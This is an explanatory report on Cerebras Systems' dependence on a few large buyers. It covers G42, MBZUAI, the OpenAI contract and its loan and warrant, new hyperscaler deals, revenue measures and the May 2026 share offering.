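# Cerebras's three hyperscaler customers and its reliance on a few large buyers

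## What Cerebras sells and how reliance on customers is measured

Cerebras Systems is a company in Sunnyvale, California, that builds AI computers around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. It was founded in 2016 and has traded on Nasdaq since May 2026. By November 2026 it had signed three hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Microsoft. Most of its revenue still came from three other buyers. Two are in Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The third is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. How much the new contracts reduce Cerebras's reliance on these three depends on what each customer has agreed to buy. It also depends on the measure used, because the largest customer is not the same across revenue, unpaid customer bills and the order book.

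### The chip and the case for speed

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and then cut them apart. Cerebras turns the entire wafer into a single chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine. According to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*, a 12-inch wafer could otherwise hold dozens or even hundreds of chips, and Cerebras says its chip is about 58 times the size of a GPU, the kind of processor that Nvidia sells and most AI models run on. The size leaves room for a large amount of SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself. GPUs mostly rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in separate stacks beside the processor.

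That difference matters most in inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. A model can read the user's input in parallel, but it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. This second stage draws very heavily on memory. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, based his sales case on this in the August 2026 earnings call, reproduced in Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. He distinguished speed, the tokens per second that a single user receives, from throughput, the tokens per second that a machine produces for all users. He said GPUs offer high throughput at low speed and lose much of that throughput when operators push for more speed, while Cerebras's systems offer very high speed and only moderate throughput. The company therefore sells fast answers at a premium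 price. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported a speed of 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is less clear whether the design stays efficient as models grow, which Kansal (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, named as the open question about the company. Feldman replied in August that serving GPT-5.6 Sol had removed any doubt about large models. Serving it does show that the chip can run a large model, but gives little evidence of what that costs. In the same call, Feldman promoted joint systems in which AMD or Amazon chips process the input and Cerebras's chip generates the answer. He promoted them as having up to five times the throughput, so the wafer evidently needs help in that area.

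### The ways of buying

A customer can buy the machines and install them in its own data center. Cerebras books that revenue when control of the machines passes to the buyer, usually at shipment or delivery, according to its first-quarter report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026). One big order can therefore raise revenue in one quarter and leave the next much lower. Hardware revenue was $110.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $54.1 million in the second. A hardware buyer's share of Cerebras's revenue can fall sharply from one quarter to the next even if the buyer's plans haven't changed.

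With dedicated cloud capacity, Cerebras keeps the machines, runs them in data centers it leases, and reserves a block of computing for one customer. The contracts are generally take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the block whether or not it uses it. Cerebras earns the revenue over the term of the service.

On-demand customers commit to much less. They pay for tokens as they use them or buy a bundle in advance, and some rent capacity for a fixed period to train a model. Many customers start this way and move to dedicated capacity as their use grows. On-demand customers can also leave easily, which is a risk for Cerebras because its data center leases run longer than most of its inference contracts and are hard to end early.

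Finally, customers can reach Cerebras's machines through another company's cloud or marketplace. The 10-Q names AWS Marketplace, Microsoft Marketplace and Hugging Face, among others. A listing shows Cerebras's services to the host's customers, but the host need not buy any computing itself. For example, Cerebras was already on Microsoft's marketplace in June 2026, months before it announced Microsoft as a customer. The AWS agreement goes beyond a listing, since AWS leases Cerebras systems for its own data centers.

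Cerebras's accounts divide revenue into only two lines, hardware and "cloud and other services," which also includes support and custom modeling work. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million, about two thirds of the total, and hardware brought in $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). A year earlier, hardware was the larger of the two. Neither line shows how much revenue came through partners, although Feldman now treats third-party clouds as a separate sales channel, alongside direct hardware sales and Cerebras's own cloud, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) in the Chinese daily Securities Times (证券时报).

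### Who counts as a hyperscaler

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centers and rents computing to others. AWS, Oracle and Microsoft all fit this definition. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), a Russian trade report on the Microsoft deal, also puts the number of hyperscaler customers at three.

The term "hyperscaler" is loosely defined, though. Cerebras wrote in June 2026 that its customers included "hyperscalers", but AWS was the only one it named among its significant customers. A definition that included any very large buyer of computing would also cover OpenAI. Hyperscalers would then already account for most of Cerebras's order book, and its heavy reliance on OpenAI would be mistaken for a broadening of its customer base. OpenAI buys computing mainly to run its own models, so it should not count as a hyperscaler.

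### Revenue, receivables and backlog

Customer concentration is the share of a company's business that comes from its few largest customers. The most familiar measure uses revenue. Cerebras's quarterly report lists every customer that supplied 10% or more of total revenue in the period. The table in the financial notes labels these customers A and B, but the risk section gives their names with the same percentages. In the first quarter of 2026, Customer A was MBZUAI, at 63% of revenue, and Customer B was G42, at 11%.

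A footnote adds that G42 and MBZUAI are related parties with respect to each other, a label accountants use when, for instance, one party can control or significantly influence the other. The table still lists them as separate customers. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, G42's share fell from 64% to 11% while MBZUAI's rose from 24% to 63%, so their combined share fell only from 88% to 74%. Listing them separately is useful because each could cut its orders or fail to pay on its own. But the risks that Cerebras itself describes, such as a change in the laws of the United Arab Emirates or the refusal of a US export license, could easily affect both at once, so for those risks they amount to one buyer.

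The 10% threshold also leaves out growing customers that are still below it. OpenAI brought in $16.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, which works out to 8.7% of revenue, so it doesn't appear in the table.

Receivables, the bills that customers have not yet paid, measure a different exposure, namely how much Cerebras would lose if a customer defaulted. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed 78% of them. Three months later, three customers together owed 86%. One of the three, Customer C, which the filing does not name, owed 32% although it had supplied less than a tenth of the quarter's revenue.

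This measure can greatly understate Cerebras's reliance on customers that pay in advance, because they owe nothing. On March 31, 2026, Cerebras held $368.4 million in customer deposits, nearly six times its receivables of $62.6 million. OpenAI had also lent Cerebras about $1 billion, which Cerebras repays partly by subtracting OpenAI's bills from what it owes. Bills settled this way leave no receivables, however much Cerebras depends on the customer.

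Backlog is contracted revenue that Cerebras has not yet recognized, which its filings call remaining performance obligations. It stood at $25.0 billion at the end of March 2026, about 49 times the company's 2025 revenue, and at $25.4 billion at the end of June. In its 10-Q, Cerebras attributes "a significant amount" of the March figure to OpenAI but gives no percentage. OpenAI was too small a source of revenue to appear in the same filing's revenue table.

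Backlog also has limits as a measure of customer reliance. Cerebras expected to recognize only 16% of the March backlog, or about $4 billion, within two years, and the timing depends on when it can deliver. Pay-as-you-go customers barely count toward backlog because they haven't committed to buy anything. Even a major signed deal may be missing from backlog and leave the reported concentration unchanged. Feldman told analysts in August that the backlog included nothing from AWS or any other hyperscaler, about two months after Cerebras and AWS concluded their commercial agreement. He expected the first hyperscaler revenue around the middle of 2027.

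### From GAAP revenue to core revenue

Two items complicate any calculation of a customer's share, and both come from Cerebras's arrangements with its largest customers.

A customer warrant gives a customer the right to buy Cerebras shares at a set price, often a nominal one. If a customer pays $100 for computing and also receives share rights worth $10, Cerebras has in substance sold the computing for $90. Cerebras therefore estimates the warrant's value when granting it, records that value as an asset, and deducts it from revenue as the related sales come in, without paying out any cash. For example, it recorded an asset of $152.4 million for a warrant that let G42 buy shares at one cent each. By June 30, 2026, the balance for all customers had reached $1.13 billion, all of which will be deducted from future revenue.

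Pass-through revenue has the opposite effect. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Cerebras pays certain data center costs, such as rent, power and security, and then bills OpenAI for them. Cerebras counts the full amount as revenue, although it earns almost nothing on it. In the second quarter of 2026, it paid $14.1 million in such costs and billed $14.5 million for them.

Revenue under standard US accounting rules, known as GAAP, includes the pass-through billing and is reduced by the warrant deduction. Cerebras's own measure, core revenue, excludes the pass-through billing and adds back the warrant deduction. In the third quarter of 2026, GAAP revenue was $210.8 million. Subtracting $16.4 million of pass-through revenue and adding back $36.4 million of warrant amortization gives about $230.8 million, which differs from the $230.9 million Cerebras reported because of rounding.

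| 2026, $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Less: pass-through revenue | 4.1 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Plus: warrant amortization | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |

The adjustment can change whether revenue appears to rise or fall. Between the first and second quarters, GAAP revenue fell by 7% while core revenue rose by 10%. In its first-quarter results, however, Cerebras (2026) reported core revenue slightly below the GAAP figure, because the warrant deductions had barely begun.

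Removing the pass-through billing seems right to us if the question is how much computing Cerebras sells. Adding back the warrants is harder to defend, because Cerebras gave them to customers as part of the deals that brought in their business, and its other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. Leaving out that cost makes large customers look cheaper to win than they were.

The choice between GAAP and core revenue has made only a modest difference to measured customer concentration so far. Cerebras publishes customer shares only as percentages of GAAP revenue, but OpenAI's share of core revenue can be estimated for the first quarter. Subtracting the quarter's $4.1 million of pass-through revenue (assuming that all of it came from OpenAI) from OpenAI's $16.9 million and adding back $0.8 million of warrant amortization gives $13.6 million. That is 7.1% of core revenue, compared with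 8.7% on the GAAP basis. The core share won't always be the lower of the two. By the second quarter, the warrant amortization charged against cloud revenue was $16.2 million, already more than the pass-through revenue.

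## G42 and MBZUAI as the main buyers, 2023 to 2025

Cerebras's revenue tripled from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, as G42 began buying in volume. G42 accounted for 83% of the 2023 total, according to the *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras's first public prospectus, filed in September 2024. All other customers together bought about $13 million, less than the company's total revenue in 2022.

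G42's portfolio includes energy, finance, cloud and healthcare companies. It was the launch customer for Condor Galaxy, a network of AI supercomputers that G42 and Cerebras announced in July 2023. G42 was both Cerebras's largest buyer and an investor in the company.

According to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*, G42 ordered $300 million of equipment in April 2024 and a month later committed to spend $1.43 billion on Condor Galaxy by February 2025. That commitment was about 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. G42 accounted for $119.1 million of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, which Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* puts at 87% of total revenue and 97% of hardware revenue.

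G42 got a lower price for buying in volume. Cerebras's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from 50.5% in the first half of 2023 to 41.1% in the first half of 2024. Sacra's *Cerebras Margins Compressed by G42 Discount* attributes the drop mainly to a volume discount on a large fixed-price order, though a fall in services' share of revenue also contributed.

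The committed $1.43 billion seems to have reached Cerebras late, if all of it did. G42 and MBZUAI together brought in about $685 million of revenue in 2024 and 2025. Adding the deposits and advance billings that Cerebras held from all its customers at the end of 2025 brings the total to about $1.2 billion. The comparison is rough because some of G42's spending may not have counted as Cerebras revenue, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about treating a signed commitment as a revenue forecast.

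### How the orders financed Cerebras

Cerebras's cash flow for 2024 shows how an anchor customer can help a company. Cerebras lost $101.4 million on its operations that year and raised only $85 million by selling shares, but its operations produced $452.0 million in cash because customers paid $640.3 million more in deposits than it used up. Without that $640.3 million, operations would have consumed about $188 million in cash. In its final prospectus of May 2026, Cerebras (2026) said that "substantial advance payments" from G42 and MBZUAI had reduced its need for working capital.

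This money helped Cerebras pay for wafers, memory and assembly, which it has to do long before it can deliver a machine. In 2024 it added $145.0 million to its inventories. When a customer pays in advance, Cerebras has to finance much less of this itself. A large, predictable order also gives suppliers a reason to reserve capacity and lets Cerebras learn from building the same system many times.

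If a customer doesn't follow a deposit with purchase orders, it can demand back whatever Cerebras has not already paid to outside suppliers. Cerebras also had to keep part of the cash for work on that customer's contracts. The deposits were therefore like a loan that Cerebras repaid in machines. In 2025 the machines it delivered were worth more than the new deposits it received, so the balance fell by $285.9 million to $354.5 million, and operations used $10.0 million of cash even though revenue rose 76%.

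### The first share offering and the security review

On June 17, 2024, Cerebras confidentially submitted a draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In a later draft that August, Cerebras (2024) acknowledged that one primary customer supported a substantial portion of its business and wrote that it was trying to diversify. It filed the statement publicly on September 30.

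Investors noticed the concentration at once. In *Quick S-1 Teardown*, Turck recalled that he had considered the software company C3 highly concentrated when its two largest customers made up 26% of revenue. Cerebras got 87% of its revenue from a single customer. G42 also published no accounts, as Argaam Weekend pointed out, so outsiders could not check whether it could meet a commitment of more than $1 billion.

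G42 had also arranged to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, enough to lift its stake above 5%, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. At the agreed $14.66 a share, that would have bought about 22.9 million shares, or roughly 14% of the company based on its share count at the end of 2024, excluding employee stock options. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel, can review such purchases for risks to national security. On the day of the filing, Jordan Novet, a CNBC reporter whose post appears in DevX (2024), noted that G42 could gain more control by buying more equipment, and that Cerebras did not know whether CFIUS would approve the share purchase.

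The CFIUS review delayed the offering. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025, but G42 never made the purchase. Cerebras removed the share agreement from its books on April 15, 2025, when the commitment to buy expired. It is unclear why G42 let the commitment expire when the terms had become very favorable. Cerebras valued the unused part of the agreement at $363.3 million at the end of 2024, and in September 2025 other investors paid $36.23 a share, about two and a half times G42's price.

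The expired agreement also distorted Cerebras's reported profits. An obligation to sell shares cheaply becomes a larger liability as the shares gain value. The resulting charge of $401.3 million, which Climateer Investing (2026) traces to the G42 deal, accounted for most of the company's 2024 loss. When the agreement expired, Cerebras booked the remaining $363.3 million as a gain. It reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025, although it lost $145.9 million on its operations.

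On October 3, 2025, Cerebras asked to withdraw the filing. Days earlier it had raised $1.1 billion privately at an $8.1 billion valuation, and Feldman had said the money would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). Particle News' *Cerebras Withdraws IPO Filing, Plans to Refile After $1.1 Billion Raise* summarizes his explanation that the company still intended to list but first had to update its financial information and its description of its cloud and inference business, which had changed.

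Cerebras had not revised its prospectus since September 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). Its twelve-month revenue had since doubled from $206 million to about $420 million, so the prospectus was out of date. But companies can amend a filing without withdrawing it, so Feldman's reason explains the need for new figures better than it explains the withdrawal.

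Commentators instead linked the withdrawal of Cerebras's prospectus to G42. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) described Cerebras as having pulled it "amid scrutiny from US regulators." The Machine Herald (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, said only that the security review had postponed the offering. That account fits the dates better, because the clearance came about six months before the withdrawal. A simpler possible explanation is that the private round removed the urgency by raising more than the offering's estimated $800 million, though Cerebras has not given that as its reason.

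Customer concentration alone cannot explain the failure either. Cerebras filed publicly again on April 17, 2026, as Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) reported, and completed its listing the next month. G42 and MBZUAI had supplied 86% of its 2025 revenue, almost the same share as G42 alone in the abandoned prospectus. But by then Cerebras had its contract with OpenAI.

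### From G42 to MBZUAI

MBZUAI replaced G42 as the largest customer during 2025. It supplied 62% of that year's $510.0 million in revenue, and G42 supplied 24%.

| Period | Total revenue, $ million | G42 | MBZUAI | Revenue outside the listed shares, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78.7 | 83% | not listed | about 13 |
| First half of 2024 | 136.4 | 87% | not listed | about 17 |
| 2024 | 290.3 | 85% | under 10% | about 44 |
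| 2025 | 510.0 | 24% | 62% | about 71 |

G42's purchases fell by half, from about $247 million to $122 million, while MBZUAI's rose to about $316 million. Most of the shift came after March 2025. G42 still accounted for 64% of revenue in the first quarter, but the annual figures imply that its share was only about 14% over the rest of the year, while MBZUAI's was about 71%.

Analysts disagreed about what this meant. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* credited Cerebras with offsetting its reliance on G42 by signing MBZUAI, and later OpenAI and AWS. It also misstated MBZUAI's share of 2025 revenue as 78%, which is the university's share of unpaid customer bills. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* combined the two Abu Dhabi customers' revenue shares and called the total the most glaring risk in the prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* objected less to the customers' location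 than to Cerebras's dependence on a handful of large projects, with no steady base of repeat sales.

Futurum's reading is more convincing. G42 and MBZUAI together accounted for 86% of revenue in 2025, compared with 85% from G42 alone in 2024. MBZUAI may also have bought something in 2024 without reaching the 10% reporting threshold, but Cerebras billed only $7.6 million to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that year. If it billed the university in Abu Dhabi, as the 2025 figures suggest it did later, MBZUAI's share was at most 2.6%, and the pair's combined share went from between 85% and 88% in 2024 to 86% in 2025.

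Cerebras's growth is a sign of resilience if G42 and MBZUAI make their decisions independently, because the company lost half of its largest customer's business and still grew by 76%. If the two buyers share a budget or a plan, the orders just moved from one account to another. The filings describe them as related parties, and MBZUAI's purchases rose sharply just as G42's fell. That timing makes a transfer of orders more likely but doesn't prove one.

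Revenue from customers other than G42 and MBZUAI is better evidence of diversification than percentages of total revenue. It rose from at most $44 million in 2024 to about $71 million in 2025, an increase of at least 60%. Cerebras was winning other customers, but sales to the two Abu Dhabi buyers grew about as fast, so their combined share of revenue hardly changed.

MBZUAI also replaced G42 as the customer that owed Cerebras the most. G42 owed 91% of receivables at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI owed 78% a year later. Over that year, the sums at risk fell from about $125 million to $39 million, far less than the deposits Cerebras was holding. By the end of 2025, the main danger from these buyers was that they would stop ordering, which would have done much more damage than a default on existing bills.

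### The two G42 warrants

Semafor reported on December 22, 2025, that G42 was no longer listed as an investor in Cerebras. That same month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant to buy up to 1,857,516 shares at one cent each, which G42 exercised in full in January 2026. Cerebras issued a second warrant in April for 1,655,975 shares at the same price, and G42 exercised it within the month.

G42 paid about $35,000 for the 3.5 million shares, which were worth about $650 million at the May offering price of $185. In June 2026 they made up about 1.6% of the company, far less than the stake CFIUS had reviewed. The shares carry no votes, but holders can convert them into ordinary voting shares.

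Both warrants were fully vested, so G42 could take the shares without reaching any further purchase target. The December warrant's value of $152.4 million, about $82 a share, exceeded G42's total purchases in 2025. At the end of that year, Cerebras classed $60.9 million of this value as a current asset, which suggests that it expected substantial orders from G42 within a year. The warrants therefore seem more like a large payment to keep a customer whose purchases had just halved than compensation for the share purchase that never happened.

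### Export licenses and UAE policy

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its licensing rules for exporting certain chips to countries including the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras obtained a license to send its CS-2 system to G42 in the UAE. By September 2024 it hadn't needed to use the license, because every machine G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or going there, and domestic sales require no export license.

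This arrangement also hid G42's importance in Cerebras's geographic figures, which assign revenue by the customer's billing address. On that basis, 97% of its 2024 revenue counted as American. In 2025 the share billed to Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 3% to 63%, or $322.2 million, close to the amount MBZUAI spent. Billing addresses don't establish where the machines went, but if Cerebras shipped many of them to Abu Dhabi, its revenue had become more exposed to US licensing decisions even as its reported dependence on G42 fell.

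Keeping the machines in the United States only partly protects Cerebras from US restrictions. In 2024 the company warned of a proposed rule that would make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers and tell the government when some of them trained large AI models. It also warned that the government could deny export licenses or attach conditions to them, and that slow approvals could push buyers toward other suppliers.

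Cerebras links its business with G42 and MBZUAI to the UAE's national AI strategy, which aims to make the country a center for AI by 2031. Cerebras listed changes in UAE law in the *Risk Factors* of its April 2026 prospectus, but a change in the strategy alone could also reduce the two customers' orders. G42 has cut ties with foreign companies for geopolitical reasons before, according to Argaam Weekend.

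## The OpenAI contract, December 2025 to June 2026

On December 24, 2025, OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras. The Information, which took the date from securities filings, noted that news of Nvidia's multibillion-dollar deal for Groq, another maker of inference chips, broke the same day. Cerebras values its contract with OpenAI, the master relationship agreement, at more than $20 billion, or about 39 times its 2025 revenue. G42's $1.43 billion commitment in 2024 was about 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue.

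### What OpenAI agreed to buy

The agreement sets the quantity in megawatts of electrical power that the installed machines can draw, not in chips. Cerebras must deliver the capacity in tranches from 2026 through 2028 and run it for a term of three or four years. OpenAI has the option to extend the term to a maximum of five years.

At $20 billion, the price is about $27 million per megawatt. If all 750 megawatts were running at once, OpenAI would pay roughly $5.0 billion a year under a four-year term or $6.7 billion a year under a three-year term. The lower figure is nearly ten times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025.

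OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, for deployment by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2.0 gigawatts. At the same price, the extra capacity would be worth about $33 billion more. Cerebras did not count on this purchase in its accounts for the end of 2025, where it judged that the share rights tied to the extra capacity were not "probable of vesting."

The early capacity will run in Cerebras's own cloud. OpenAI can choose among deployment options for later tranches, and Cerebras warned that the choice could shift revenue between its hardware and cloud lines. Because Cerebras books hardware revenue at delivery and cloud revenue over time, OpenAI's choices could make Cerebras's revenue rise sharply or level off even if OpenAI buys the same amount of computing.

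Public estimates of the contract's value doubled within three months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported on January 14 that the companies had not disclosed terms and that people familiar with the deal put it at more than $10 billion. The founders' letter in Cerebras's final prospectus gives more than $20 billion for the same 750 megawatts. Both figures are minimums, so they don't strictly conflict, but the reason for the gap is unclear.

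The two companies also agreed to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together. They had already launched Codex-Spark, a coding model that Cerebras says produces more than 1,000 tokens per second. Joint design should make it harder for OpenAI to switch to another supplier, because a model designed for one chip may run less well on others. It could also tie Cerebras's product plans more closely to one customer's needs.

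### The loan

In January 2026, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1.0 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the loan in April, when Cerebras disclosed it in its public filing. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc* lists a secured promissory note dated January 5, which is evidently for this loan. Cerebras may spend the money only on building the infrastructure and related capabilities it needs to serve OpenAI. It keeps the money in a restricted account, and OpenAI has first claim on the balance.

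The loan carries 6% interest and is due by the end of 2032. Cerebras can repay it in cash, or in computing, hardware or data center charges that it would otherwise bill to OpenAI. If Cerebras supplies $100 of computing this way, OpenAI pays nothing for it, the debt falls by $100, and the interest that has built up on that $100 counts as paid. The loan works much like the deposits that G42 and MBZUAI paid in advance if all goes well, but OpenAI has the rights of a secured lender if it doesn't.

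Under the formal schedule, Cerebras repays the loan in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered the last tranche of the first 250 megawatts. It began repaying through services earlier, and by March 31, 2026, it had credited $21.6 million of bills against the loan. It classed $621.3 million of the remaining $982.9 million as a current liability, which usually means a debt due within a year. Cerebras therefore seems to have expected to supply OpenAI with several hundred million dollars of services by March 2027 without receiving new cash for them.

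The credited bills also exceeded the $16.9 million in revenue that Cerebras recognized from OpenAI in the first quarter. OpenAI probably paid for most or all of that quarter's service with money it had already lent Cerebras.

The loan affects reported revenue in another way. Accounting rules treat a customer's early payment partly as financing, so Cerebras records interest expense on the money and adds the same amount to deferred revenue, which becomes revenue as Cerebras delivers the service. This interest came to $18.9 million in the first quarter, more than the revenue from OpenAI. Cerebras paid none of it in cash, but it will raise the revenue Cerebras reports from OpenAI in later periods above what OpenAI pays for the service.

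### The warrant

Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. If OpenAI bought them all, it would own about 13% of the company, based on the June 2026 share count and excluding employee stock awards. The shares are the same nonvoting class that G42 received.

G42 could take all its warrant shares at once. OpenAI's vest in stages, meaning that it gains the right to buy each batch only after a particular milestone:

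- The first 4,459,337 shares vested in January 2026, when OpenAI funded the loan.
- Further batches vest as Cerebras delivers the committed 750 megawatts.
- Others vest only as Cerebras delivers capacity under the 1.25-gigawatt option.
- One batch vests when either Cerebras's market value or OpenAI's payments reach a set level, whichever happens first.

Most of these terms tie OpenAI's reward to growth in its business with Cerebras. Under the last one, however, a rise in Cerebras's share price could release the shares even if OpenAI had bought nothing beyond its commitment.

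The first batch of share rights made the loan expensive for Cerebras. OpenAI lent $1.0 billion and received rights that Cerebras valued at $366 million when it granted the warrant. OpenAI was also entitled to full repayment. Cerebras deducts the cost of the share rights from revenue over time and does not treat it as interest.

| Price per share | Shares vested on funding the loan | Full warrant |
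|---|---|---|
| $82.02 (value at grant, December 2025) | $0.37 billion | $2.74 billion |
| $185.00 (offering price, May 2026) | $0.82 billion | $6.19 billion |
| $201.01 (market price, June 5, 2026) | $0.90 billion | $6.72 billion |

Cerebras deducts the warrant's value at grant from revenue, so the deduction doesn't rise with the share price. If Cerebras deducted the whole warrant from a $20 billion contract, the discount would be about 14%. The discount on the committed capacity must be smaller, because some of the shares depend on the optional capacity. The cost to Cerebras's other shareholders, though, depends on what the shares are worth when OpenAI takes them. At the offering price, they were worth more than twice their value at grant.

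OpenAI was still a prospective shareholder in June, as far as the share counts show. Cerebras had 3,682,000 nonvoting shares outstanding on June 17, exactly the total it had issued to G42 and the landlord of a Canadian data center. Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) described OpenAI as "also a shareholder," but the warrant gave it only a right to become one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a personal investor in Cerebras, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*, and court documents show that the two companies considered a partnership as early as 2017.

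OpenAI has good reasons to want Cerebras to succeed. It needs the computing capacity, Cerebras owes it money and plans to repay it in computing, and its share rights gain value as Cerebras grows. These ties also make Cerebras dependent on OpenAI. If OpenAI had to cut its spending, Cerebras could lose both its largest source of future orders and a likely source of further financing.

### What happens to the loan if the agreement ends

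The agreement requires Cerebras to deliver each tranche by a set date, across a specified number of data centers and with a minimum capacity. If Cerebras misses the dates, or its service falls far enough below the promised level, OpenAI can terminate all or part of the agreement. Smaller delays can reduce the fees OpenAI pays.

If the contract is terminated for any reason other than a material breach that OpenAI has failed to correct, or if certain trigger events occur, OpenAI can tell the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions and take control of the money in the restricted account. It can also demand immediate repayment of the loan's outstanding principal and accrued interest. Cerebras would then have to pay in cash any interest it could have cleared by supplying computing. A full year of interest on the end-of-March balance would be about $59 million.

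A demand like this could have caused serious trouble in early 2026. Cerebras held $1.03 billion of restricted cash at the end of March, slightly more than it owed OpenAI. But it had held $229 million of restricted cash before the loan arrived, so some of the balance may have been set aside for other purposes. The share offering in May raised about six times the amount of the loan, which removed most of this danger.

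Cerebras's data center leases are a larger exposure. At the end of March, the company owed $460.3 million in future payments on leases in force. It had signed others worth about $2.3 billion that had not started, and it added about $1.6 billion more in the second quarter. Much of the new space is presumably for OpenAI, which reimburses rent and power costs under the agreement. If OpenAI left, Cerebras would have to find other customers for the space or cover the costs itself.

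Even if the contract runs its full course, Cerebras's leases could outlast it. The leases in force at the end of March had an average of 4.8 years left, while OpenAI has committed to only three or four years of service. OpenAI alone can choose to extend the service to five years, which would cover most of the difference.

OpenAI would also lose its unvested warrant shares by leaving. The warrant expires in December 2035, or five business days after OpenAI no longer has any binding purchase commitment or payment obligation, if that comes first. OpenAI would keep any shares it had already bought. This gives OpenAI an incentive to stay, but the incentive depends on Cerebras's share price and would weaken in a downturn, when OpenAI might be most tempted to cut back.

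### The exclusivity clause

In the *Risk Factors* section of its April 2026 prospectus, Cerebras disclosed that some customer agreements, including OpenAI's, limit its dealings with "certain named competitors" of those customers, including what it may sell them. It warned that the restrictions could keep it from working with major technology companies that lead the AI industry and could limit its ability to diversify.

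Neither that passage nor the matching one in Cerebras's June quarterly report names the competitors. The contract must identify them, since the restriction applies to "named" companies. But Cerebras removed confidential passages from several of the important contracts it filed, according to BamSEC's list, so the names may not be public. It is also unclear how long the restriction lasts and which products it covers.

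The clause could make it harder for Cerebras to reduce its reliance on OpenAI, because few other companies could buy enough computing to balance a contract of more than $20 billion. Apart from the large cloud providers, the most likely candidates are other frontier model developers, which are OpenAI's most direct competitors. If the clause covers the largest of them, Cerebras has agreed not to pursue some of the few customers that could provide that balance.

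The restriction did not stop Cerebras from signing a binding term sheet with AWS in March 2026, less than three months after the OpenAI agreement, so either AWS is not on the list or the clause does not cover what AWS is leasing. Cerebras can also run some models made by OpenAI's rivals. In its first-quarter results, it announced customer trials of Gemma 4, a Google DeepMind model whose weights anyone can download. But serving that model to other businesses is different from selling computing to Google, and it brings in far less than a large developer could spend.

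It is unclear whether a named competitor could rent Cerebras's machines through another company's cloud. If it could, sales through hyperscalers would partly get around the clause. If not, the clause would also limit how much demand the hyperscalers could bring.

### A large order book and little revenue

The agreement changed Cerebras's future business well before it had much effect on revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras still depended on Abu Dhabi for most of its revenue. G42 and MBZUAI, both based there, together accounted for about $143 million of the $193.4 million total, OpenAI for $16.9 million, and all other customers for about $33 million.

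Cerebras had a backlog of $25.0 billion on March 31 but did not publish OpenAI's share. If the contract is worth more than $20 billion and Cerebras had recognized only $16.9 million of it as revenue, a rough estimate is that OpenAI accounted for over 80% of the backlog. The contract value and the backlog may not cover exactly the same items, but the true share could well be higher, because the remaining $5 billion would be a lot for customers who together bought $510 million in 2025.

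The backlog figure excludes the 1.25-gigawatt option, which OpenAI may never exercise. It includes the data center costs that Cerebras will bill to OpenAI for the first 250 megawatts, but not those for the other 500 megawatts, which Cerebras could not yet estimate reliably. Revenue from the agreement could therefore exceed the amount now in the backlog, though Cerebras would make almost no profit on the difference.

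In June, Cerebras forecast core revenue of $855 million to $865 million for 2026, about 69% more than in 2025. Its March backlog was about 29 times the 2026 forecast, and Cerebras expected to recognize most of it as revenue after March 2028.

While Cerebras built the capacity for OpenAI, it needed G42 and MBZUAI to keep buying, and it needed OpenAI to justify the money it was spending on that capacity. Signing OpenAI therefore added a second dependence before it could begin to replace the first, and a problem with either could have hurt the company.

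### The May 2026 share offering

Cerebras went public in May 2026. Its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated May 4, offered 28 million shares. Strong demand led the company to raise the price range from $115–$125 to $150–$160 and then to sell 30 million shares at $185, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras stock nearly doubles on day one*. The shares opened at $350 on May 14 and closed almost 70% above the offering price. The underwriters also bought the 4.5 million extra shares available to them, which brought the total raised to $6.4 billion, or about $6.2 billion after costs.

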